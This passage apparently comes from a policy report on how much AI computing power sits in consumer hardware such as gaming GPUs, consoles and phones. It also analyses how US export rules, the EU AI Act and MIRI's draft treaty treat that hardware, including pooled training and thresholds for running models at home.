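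If 4 percent of gaming cards have at least 24 GB of memory, the same share assumed earlier for fast cards, those cards could run about 10 million copies at once, or 6 to 14 million using the low and high counts of gaming cards. With each card available eight hours a day, an average of 3.3 million copies would be running at any time. Li and colleagues found that a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, needs 5.3 GiB. If half of all gaming cards have at least 8 GB, they could run 125 million copies of it.

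Far fewer data-center chips could do the same work as consumer cards because they can process many users' requests together, which is called batching. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia B200. Their energy and power figures imply that it finished an answer every 25 seconds when it handled one request at a time, and every 0.6 seconds when it handled 64 together. An RTX 4090 has about an eighth of the B200's memory bandwidth. Ten million RTX 4090s, each serving one person around the clock, would therefore answer about as many questions as 30,000 B200s handling 64 requests at a time, or up to 120,000 if only the RTX 4090s stored the model at 4 bits. Those B200s would make up at most 1.6 percent of the AI chip capacity sold by the end of 2025, while the rated capacity of the ten million RTX 4090s equals about 17 percent of it.

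Consumer cards could run far fewer copies of the strongest open models. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 14 of the 24 GB cards per copy, so 10 million cards could run at most about 700,000 copies. If the cards' owners connected them over the internet, each copy would probably generate only about one token per second, as BLOOM did on Petals.

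## How export rules separate consumer chips from data-center chips

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. Whether the rules cover a chip depends on a score based on its rated speed and on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed it for data centers. Most consumer hardware scores far below the thresholds. The fastest gaming cards exceed the main threshold, but a company can ship them to China if it notifies the U.S. government first and the government does not object.

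### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers these controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per input number

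TPP is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, where a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Only dense rates count, so a manufacturer's sparse figures do not raise the score. Multiplying the rate by the bit length removes most of the effect of precision. The RTX 5090 performs 838 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 1,676 trillion at 4 bits, and both give a score of 6,704. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest one applies.

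BIS added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller data-center chips. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimeters, excluding any parts with older, flat transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimeters has a density of 8. Four of these chips would have a combined TPP above 4,800, and the density test covers each one individually.

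### The "designed or marketed" test

BIS treats chips more strictly if the manufacturer designs or markets them for data centers. The table shows what an exporter needs before shipping a chip to China under the 2023 thresholds.

| TPP | Chips designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | license | notification |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | license at a density of 5.92 or more; notification from 1.6 to under 5.92 | neither |
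| 1,600 to under 2,400 | license at a density of 5.92 or more; notification from 3.2 to under 5.92 | neither |
| Under 1,600 | neither | neither |

To use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 25 days before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then assess the security risk. If they refuse, the exporter has to apply for a license. The exception does not allow sales to military users.

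BIS later split the exception in two, according to the notice *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*. NAC still applies to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Shipments to less restricted countries now fall under Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which requires no notification.

The next table shows how chips discussed earlier score under the rules. The scores are calculated from the manufacturers' rated speeds and are not official classifications. The phone's score covers only its NPU, while the legal definition adds up all the processing units on a chip.

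| Chip | Speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (data center) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | license |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 838 at 8 bits | 6,704 | notification |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | notification |
| L40 (data center) | 181 at 16 bits | 2,896 | license or notification |
| RTX 5070 (gaming) | 246.9 at 8 bits | 1,975 | neither |
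| Xbox Series X (console) | 49 at 8 bits | 392 | neither |
| iPhone 17 Pro (phone) | 35 at 8 bits | 280 | neither |

The L40 shares a chip design with the RTX 4090 and scores slightly more than half as much, but the rules still cover it because Nvidia sells it for data centers. A gaming card with the same score would need neither a license nor a notification.

### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese version

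The 2022 rule did not cover the RTX 4090, because it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. BIS dropped that condition in 2023, which left the card's speed as the deciding factor:

660.6 × 8 = 5,285

This is 10 percent above the threshold. InfoCity's *Азербайджан в списке стран, куда ограничат поставки высокопроизводительных процессоров* (2023), citing the hardware site Wccftech, listed the RTX 4090 among the restricted products alongside data-center chips such as the H100. But the restriction on the gaming card was weaker because the card qualified for notification.

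The RTX 4090 exceeds the threshold only because TPP ignores the precision of running totals. The card performs 165.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit totals, which is the rate most relevant to training. That rate would give it a TPP score of 2,643, 45 percent below the threshold.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 for China. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists it among the products that Nvidia adapted to the rules by disabling computing cores or links between chips. To stay below a TPP of 4,800, the card has to perform fewer than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at least 9 percent less than the original. If Nvidia cut no more than necessary, a buyer could make up the difference with about one extra card for every ten. TPP does not count memory, so the Chinese version could keep the full 24 GB.

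Nvidia's release of the RTX 4090D also suggests that the company did not expect to sell many original RTX 4090s in China through notifications. IAPS concluded in 2024 that Chinese organizations probably had partial legal access to high-end gaming cards, at BIS's discretion.

### The next generation of gaming cards

The threshold was still 4,800 TPP when Nvidia introduced the RTX 50 series. Nvidia advertises these cards by their sparse 4-bit speed, so a card's TPP is twice its advertised "AI TOPS", and the threshold equals 2,400 AI TOPS. The RTX 5090 is well above that at 3,352, while the RTX 5070, at 988, and the RTX 5060, at 614, are far below.

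Nvidia again made a reduced card for China, the RTX 5090D. To avoid the notification requirement, such a card's rated speed must be at least 28 percent below the RTX 5090's, about three times the cut that the RTX 4090 needed. Chinese buyers therefore lose a larger share of performance with each generation, even if BIS never tightens the threshold.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with many exceptions. The rule (BIS, 2025) kept the separate treatment of consumer chips. Companies could have used license exception ACA to ship chips to most of the world if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centers. For China, exporters would have had to show how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip, and report its memory bandwidth and whether the buyer planned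 to put it in a computing cluster.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The 2023 thresholds remained in place.

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export some data-center chips to China and began considering applications case by case. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second (BIS, 2026). This includes Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. The conditions in BIS's press statement include customer screening by the Chinese buyer and independent testing in the United States.

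The most recent rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that it leaves the technical definitions of controlled chips unchanged. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) names two license exceptions that BIS removed at the same time, and neither is NAC or ACA. The threshold of 4,800 and the "designed or marketed" test therefore still appear to determine how BIS treats gaming cards bound for China.

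The rule adds license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also restricts remote access to chips outside China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to a single site or several linked ones and equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s.

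The controlled category includes the RTX 4090, because its score exceeds 4,800, but not the RTX 4090D. Cutting a gaming card's speed by about 10 percent can therefore remove it from both the new data-center rule and the notification requirement.

### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

The "designed or marketed" test depends on what the manufacturer does, but buyers can adapt a card after the sale. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops were rebuilding gaming cards for AI work and that resellers were stockpiling them. Some workshops replaced the memory chips to give a card more memory. Others changed the card's shape, because the thick cooler on a typical gaming card makes it hard to fit many in one server.

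The 48 GB version of the RTX 4090D is an example of the first kind of change. The extra memory removed one of the main differences between the gaming card and Nvidia's L40, which also has 48 GB. It did not change the card's TPP, which counts only arithmetic. Even for cards with a TPP above 4,800, the notification requirement applies to shipments into China and not to later transfers inside the country.

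This evidence shows that rebuilding is possible and that some businesses found it worthwhile, but not how many cards they converted or how much AI work the cards did. IAPS thought Chinese organizations were probably using gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI tasks.

### Ordinary processors above the thresholds

Fixed thresholds can also cover chips that regulators did not intend to restrict. CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chips and found that some general-purpose server processors (CPUs) already met the thresholds. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to need at least a notification for export to China. Three processors from Tachyum, a smaller chip designer, and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license.

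BIS probably did not intend this. Its list of examples for the AI chip controls includes graphics processors and several other types but not CPUs. BIS did name CPUs in a separate anti-terrorism control with a lower threshold of 8 trillion operations per second. That control covers the chip in an iPhone 17 Pro, though BIS made such chips eligible for an existing exception for consumer communication devices.

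CPUs reach the AI thresholds because their designers have added units for matrix arithmetic. Sending data from a CPU to a separate AI chip takes time and requires more complicated software, so a CPU that can run a model itself is useful for inference. CSET calculates a CPU's speed as follows:

operations per second = operations per core per clock tick × number of cores × ticks per second

A hypothetical processor with 60 cores, each performing 2,000 8-bit operations per tick at 3 billion ticks per second, would perform 360 trillion operations per second and have a TPP of 2,880. CPUs have a base clock rate and a higher boost rate, and CSET notes that BIS had not specified which one to use. At a base rate of 2 billion ticks per second, the same processor would score 1,920 and fall in a lower band of the rules.

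CSET expects a growing share of CPUs to exceed the thresholds as chips improve. The processors it names are all for servers or other specialized uses, so this does not mean home PCs will soon need licenses. The AI chip controls would apply to a home CPU only if its total processing performance reached 4,800.

### Designing around each test

A threshold based on speed lets manufacturers disable just enough of a chip to fall below it, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090D. CSET expects CPU designers to do the same by turning off the units for matrix arithmetic. Manufacturers can also improve features the threshold doesn't cover, such as memory. Regulators can respond by adding more measures, as BIS did with performance density in 2023 and memory bandwidth in its 2026 licensing policy. But each addition makes the rules more complicated and may restrict more chips that have little to do with AI training.

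A test based on the intended market avoids covering every fast consumer chip, but manufacturers could get around it in a different way, by selling a chip that works well for AI training as a gaming product. The notification requirement limits this for chips with scores of 4,800 or more, because BIS can examine the product and block the exception. Chips with scores below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

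Nvidia earns more from its data-center products, so it currently has a commercial reason to keep gaming cards unattractive to data centers. IAPS warns that this could change if gaming cards became the only way for American companies to sell into China's large AI market, because those companies would then benefit from making the cards better at AI work.

IAPS nevertheless recommended that BIS keep the "designed or marketed" test for now, because it knew of no technical definition that manufacturers could not design around. It also advised BIS to refuse the license exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, and to eventually replace the market test with a technical one. The current rules seem a reasonable compromise, though they exempt the RTX 4090D, which is almost as fast as a card they cover.

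### The objection about gaming PCs

Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" in a blog post reported in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The company argued that the rule would hold back American technology without improving security, and objected that the controls covered technology already common in gaming PCs.

The legal texts partly support this objection. BIS controls computers as well as chips, so an RTX 4090 graphics card puts a gaming PC in a controlled category. Sellers have to know the rules, check their customers and, for China, notify BIS.

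Export controls do not cover the slower cards in most gaming PCs, and they include exceptions for the fastest cards. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship gaming cards to most countries without a license. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the 2023 rule as excluding certain high-end gaming chips from control. BIS said it added this exclusion so that the new thresholds would not cover more and more chips outside data centers.

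However, the exclusion covers only chips with a TPP below 4,800, and that threshold does not rise automatically as hardware improves. If mid-range cards gained 27 percent per generation, as the RTX 5090 did over the RTX 4090, the RTX 5070's successor four generations later would have a TPP of about 5,100. Unless BIS raised the threshold first, an ordinary gaming PC would then need the notification that now applies only to the most expensive ones.

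## Proposals to leave consumer hardware out of AI governance

Some researchers want AI governance to focus on large data centers and ignore home computers, much as export rules exempt most consumer chips. Ignoring home computers is sound for training frontier models. It is less well justified for smaller training runs that some laws and proposals also cover, and it gives governments no direct control over models that people run at home.

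### The case for exclusion

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large AI data centers are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can measure computing power, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Most of these advantages depend on the scale of frontier AI and don't apply to a single home computer. The paper therefore recommends excluding small-scale AI computing, and all non-AI computing, from most controls.

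Supporters of leaving consumer hardware out of AI governance argue that people use computers for their health, politics, work and social lives, so monitoring that use could reveal almost anything about them. They also expect economic harm, because people can start most digital businesses without permission, and new rules would slow them down. They warn that a government with authority over all computing could use that authority to suppress dissent or favor powerful companies.

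Leaving out consumer hardware is practical because the chips that matter most are few. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules limited to these chips would exempt almost every device and affect few owners, but they would also miss much of the computing capacity. In the middle estimate given earlier, consumer devices still had 55 percent of the combined nominal 8-bit capacity in mid-2026.

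Cost also separates frontier developers from everyone else. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions imply a price of about $520 million, and $100 million would pay for a run only about a fifth as large. Either price is far more than a hobbyist could pay.

They recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, because a rule can become too strict as well as too loose. They also warn that consumer and AI computing may become harder to separate, since someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming cards. In 2024 they considered large-scale training of this kind technically infeasible. Covenant-72B and similar runs have since shown that distributed training can work between data-center servers, but not yet between large numbers of home PCs.

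### Boundaries based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act bases its main threshold on the computing used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk across the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text.

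These thresholds apply regardless of where the hardware is or who owns it, so a training run on gaming PCs counts the same as one in a data center. In practice they still exempt individuals, because one RTX 4090 at 40 percent utilization would need about 4,800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP and 48 years to perform 10^23.

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed other parts of the act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

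Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider training compute the best available measure for choosing which general-purpose models to examine, because it correlates with both capability and risk. Developers can also estimate it before training starts. But compute is only a proxy, and a model trained on better data can outperform one trained with more compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) therefore recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it.

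### Boundaries based on chip type

Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centers. US export rules make a similar distinction with their "designed or marketed" test. This distinction is easy to apply because a gamer who buys a graphics card doesn't have to calculate anything.

The weakness of a rule limited to data-center chips is that it does not account for how many chips someone has. About 880,000 RTX 4090s in one building could carry out a training run as large as Grok 4's without being covered, while a student with a single H100, who could train only small models, would be covered.

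### Boundaries based on cluster size

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on data center clusters that had fast links and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100s or 119,000 RTX 5090s at 8-bit precision, so the requirement could not have affected a home.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop countries from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Governments would have to register and monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100e or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total in 16 H100s.

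The draft also limits training runs:

- Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty could use up to 10^23 FLOP.

The limits on unregistered hardware and on training compute work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. A small unregistered cluster could therefore train small models freely but could not easily train a prohibited one.

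The number of top gaming cards that equals 16 H100s at 8 bits is:

16 × 1,979 ÷ 838 = 37.8

The draft defines an H100-equivalent by total processing performance, the measure in US export rules. That measure uses the RTX 5090's higher rate, so a group of 38 cards would exceed the limit. At the lower rate, with running totals kept in 32 bits, it would take 76.

The next table shows how many devices of each type would exceed each limit. The memory column counts all of a device's memory, including memory that a console or phone shares between its processors.

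| Device | Number that exceeds 16 H100e | Number that exceeds 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5070 | 129 | 107 |
| Xbox Series X | 647 | 81 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 905 | 107 |

Almost no household owns this much hardware, but a gaming café, a university laboratory or an animation studio could. The draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster, even if they never work on a shared task. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on consumers and note that owning a few old consoles would not put anyone over the limit.

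The draft's wording is nevertheless broader than that aim. Its definition of AI chips includes NPUs, so a school where 107 pupils carry an iPhone 17 Pro might exceed the memory limit. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains that MIRI added this limit in response to research on pooled training and described it as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in data-center chips. Phones, consoles and current gaming cards do not have this kind of memory. Specifying high-bandwidth memory in the treaty would remove the problem with phones, and the arithmetic limit would still apply to large groups of gaming cards.

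The three kinds of boundary differ most in how they treat large numbers of consumer cards:

| Case | Training compute (EU) | Chip type | Cluster size (MIRI draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in a data center | covers runs above the threshold | covers | covers |
| 1,000 RTX 5090s in one building | covers runs above the threshold | does not cover | covers |
| 1,000 home PCs with RTX 5090s, training one model together | covers runs above the threshold | does not cover | covers |
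| One home PC running a downloaded model | does not cover | does not cover | does not cover |

### The dispute over home machines

An earlier version of MIRI's proposal drew criticism over its effect on home computers. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggested monitoring anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Its online supplement argued that this would have few side effects because AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than consumer CPUs.

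A critic replied that the comparison used the wrong hardware, because gaming cards would reach the limit long before ordinary processors and an H100 is not thousands of times faster than a gaming card. A contributor to the supplement agreed that the rule would affect gaming cards before other consumer products, and expected a treaty to classify some powerful desktop GPUs as AI chips. But the contributor defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a measure of the rule's burden, arguing that restricting the best gaming cards would be tolerable, while restricting laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

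The critic was right about the hardware, since an H100 has only 2.4 times the nominal 8-bit rate of an RTX 5090. The later draft still would not restrict the owner of a single RTX 5090, because its limit applies to groups of chips. It would affect some enthusiasts indirectly, since governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100e, which would include a sale of three RTX 5090s (about 1.3 H100e).

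Another reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low, because a cluster that size would take about 2,000 years to complete a training run as large as today's biggest, and suggested 64 instead. A MIRI researcher answered that the treaty aims to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold far below today's biggest runs. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s could complete a run of that size in six months. The higher limit would equal about 150 RTX 5090s and exempt most gaming cafés from supervision, but it would leave a smaller margin of safety.

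A limit on small clusters would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centers with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. At least at first, governments could therefore enforce only a higher limit than the one in the agreement.

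### Pooled training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that pooled training could weaken governance based on visible data centers. More people could contribute to advanced models, possibly with consumer graphics cards. If a network had no central operator, governments would have nobody to hold responsible, and it might be impossible to switch off a dangerous model running on it. However, they note that no training network was yet fully decentralized.

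*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), written by developers of pooled training, goes further and presents training on consumer machines as a direct attack on the bottleneck that compute governance relies on. The claim depends on dividing training into parts that suit home machines, which the largest documented runs have not done.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites a broader objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such systems. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every computer, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only large data centers. One purpose of excluding consumer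 hardware is to avoid that kind of total control.

Kryś and colleagues themselves expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Those companies can adopt any training method that works well for volunteers, and they have far more chips to use it on. Results so far support this view. Some start-ups aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, was about as good as K2, a much weaker model than o3.

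Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a similar reply from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware for frontier training, even if they spread it over many sites, so governments could track their chip purchases. They add that cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing and could share that information with one another.

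This reply covers companies that train across several data centers, but not cards that millions of people bought individually. Transformer also notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites, as INTELLECT-2 showed. Even so, a government could have regulated the operator of INTELLECT-2's central cluster.

### Better algorithms and faster consumer chips

Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year, and MIRI says more recent data point to a faster decline. To offset this decline, a government would have to keep lowering its limits. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency the power to lower them.

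Lower limits would soon cover home computers. If the limit of 16 H100e had to fall to a third of its level each year to keep preventing the same capabilities, a single RTX 5090 would exceed it in a little over three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor widespread consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research on better algorithms instead, which would keep home computers outside the treaty but place a heavy burden on scientists.

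Faster consumer chips reduce the number of cards needed more slowly than falling computing needs do. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 cuts the number needed for 16 H100e from 48 to 38. At that rate, the number would halve every three generations, while a threefold annual decline in computing needs would halve it in under eight months.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish between reaching a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper every year, and reaching the frontier, which has become more expensive because leading companies use better algorithms on ever larger clusters. Regulators can therefore leave out consumer hardware and still identify the most capable models, even as older capabilities spread. This approach fails if an older level of capability is already dangerous enough to need control.

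### Rules for organizers and publishers

Governments can regulate a pooled training run without inspecting the machines in it. The EU places its duties on a model's provider, usually the organization that develops the model and puts it on the market. If a consortium develops it, the provider is typically the consortium or its coordinator, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The organizer of a large pooled run might therefore have to assess the model and report it, while the people who lent their gaming cards would usually have no such duties.

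This approach suits the runs completed so far, because Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Nous Research all announced their projects publicly. It would be less effective for a network with no coordinator, or for one whose organizers stayed outside the government's reach.

Rules on releasing a model's weights, the parameters that users download, apply at a later point. Release is effectively irreversible, so a government that wants safety tests has to require them beforehand. The EU exempts some free and open-source models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk, whose providers must still notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure.

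The 10^25 FLOP threshold limits what these rules can achieve for models run at home. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, far below the threshold. Developers often train small models on much more text than that, but reaching 10^25 FLOP would take almost 70 times as much. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may need to if a dangerous model is small enough to run on a gaming card.

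### Frontier training

Leaving home computers out of AI governance is justified for frontier training. A run as large as Grok 4's could need more high-end gaming cards than people have at home. Governments would gain almost nothing by monitoring these machines, and doing so would severely invade their owners' privacy.

The exemption should apply only to consumer cards in ordinary homes and offices. Otherwise a company could fill a large building with consumer cards and remain outside the rules. A high limit on cluster capacity would bring such a building under the rules without affecting gamers or small businesses. The limit in the 2023 executive order would have done this, since a facility with 880,000 RTX 4090s has almost six times that capacity.

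### Training at lower thresholds

The case for excluding consumer hardware weakens as the threshold falls. The table gives the hardware needed to reach several thresholds in 100 days. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a frontier run, except that the extra computing for training separate copies of the model varies with the number of copies, from about 1.5 times for the smallest run to six times for the largest. The last column compares the result with the earlier assumption of 10 million home cards of at least this speed.

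| Training run (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H100s in one data center | RTX 4090s in homes | Share of such cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft, monitoring | 3 | 150 | 0.002% |
| 10^23 | EU, sign of a general-purpose model | 29 | 2,100 | 0.02% |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, prohibition | 290 | 28,000 | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 2,900 | 370,000 | 4% |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, frontier model | 29,000 | 4.9 million | 49% |
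| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 146,000 | 32 million | 320% |

Folding@home attracted at most about 0.3 percent of gaming cards and Ethereum mining about 9 percent. At those rates, a popular volunteer project could gather enough cards for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and a project that paid as well as mining could gather enough for 10^25. Nobody has shown that home cards could complete either run, because each copy of the model would have to be split among about 60 cards at 10^24 FLOP and 190 at 10^25. These technical problems currently keep home cards from reaching the lower thresholds, but better methods could solve them.

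Progress in algorithms adds to the pressure by reducing the computing needed for a given capability. If that need falls to a third each year, a capability moves up one row of the table about every two years, apart from the last row. A capability that takes half of all fast gaming cards today would take 4 percent of them in two years and 0.3 percent in four.

At these levels, governments should exempt the home machines but not the training run. They can do this with a threshold based on training compute that places the duties on the organizer. Volunteers keep their privacy, and an organizer cannot avoid responsibility by using other people's hardware. At 10^23 FLOP the duties should be light, because small companies and university groups can also reach that level.

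### Inference

Training thresholds do not apply to a person who runs a finished model at home, because that person does no training. They also own too little hardware to count as a cluster and may never contact a company that keeps records. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance cannot reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model.

Governments can still regulate large-scale inference. Kryś and colleagues point out that serving an open model to many users takes specialized chips, which operators usually keep in data centers. But such rules would not help if one person with a single copy of the model could do serious damage.

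Excluding home inference is still the right policy, because the alternative is monitoring what people do on their own computers. Scher and colleagues also say controls on inference would have to be more invasive than the controls they propose for training. Models on home machines can be misused even if they are excluded, so safety depends on what developers release and how well society can withstand misuse.

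Sastry and colleagues therefore want to use large, governable data centers to build defenses before dangerous capabilities spread to hardware that governments cannot control. For example, a company with a frontier model could find and fix software flaws before people can run an equally capable model at home. Kryś and colleagues also support more research on making society resilient.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that can run on a single gaming card trailed the frontier by about 6 to 12 months, so a yearly review of thresholds could come too late. Regulators could instead test each leading model for dangerous capabilities when it appears, and treat a positive result as a warning that models running on home computers may have the same capability within a year.
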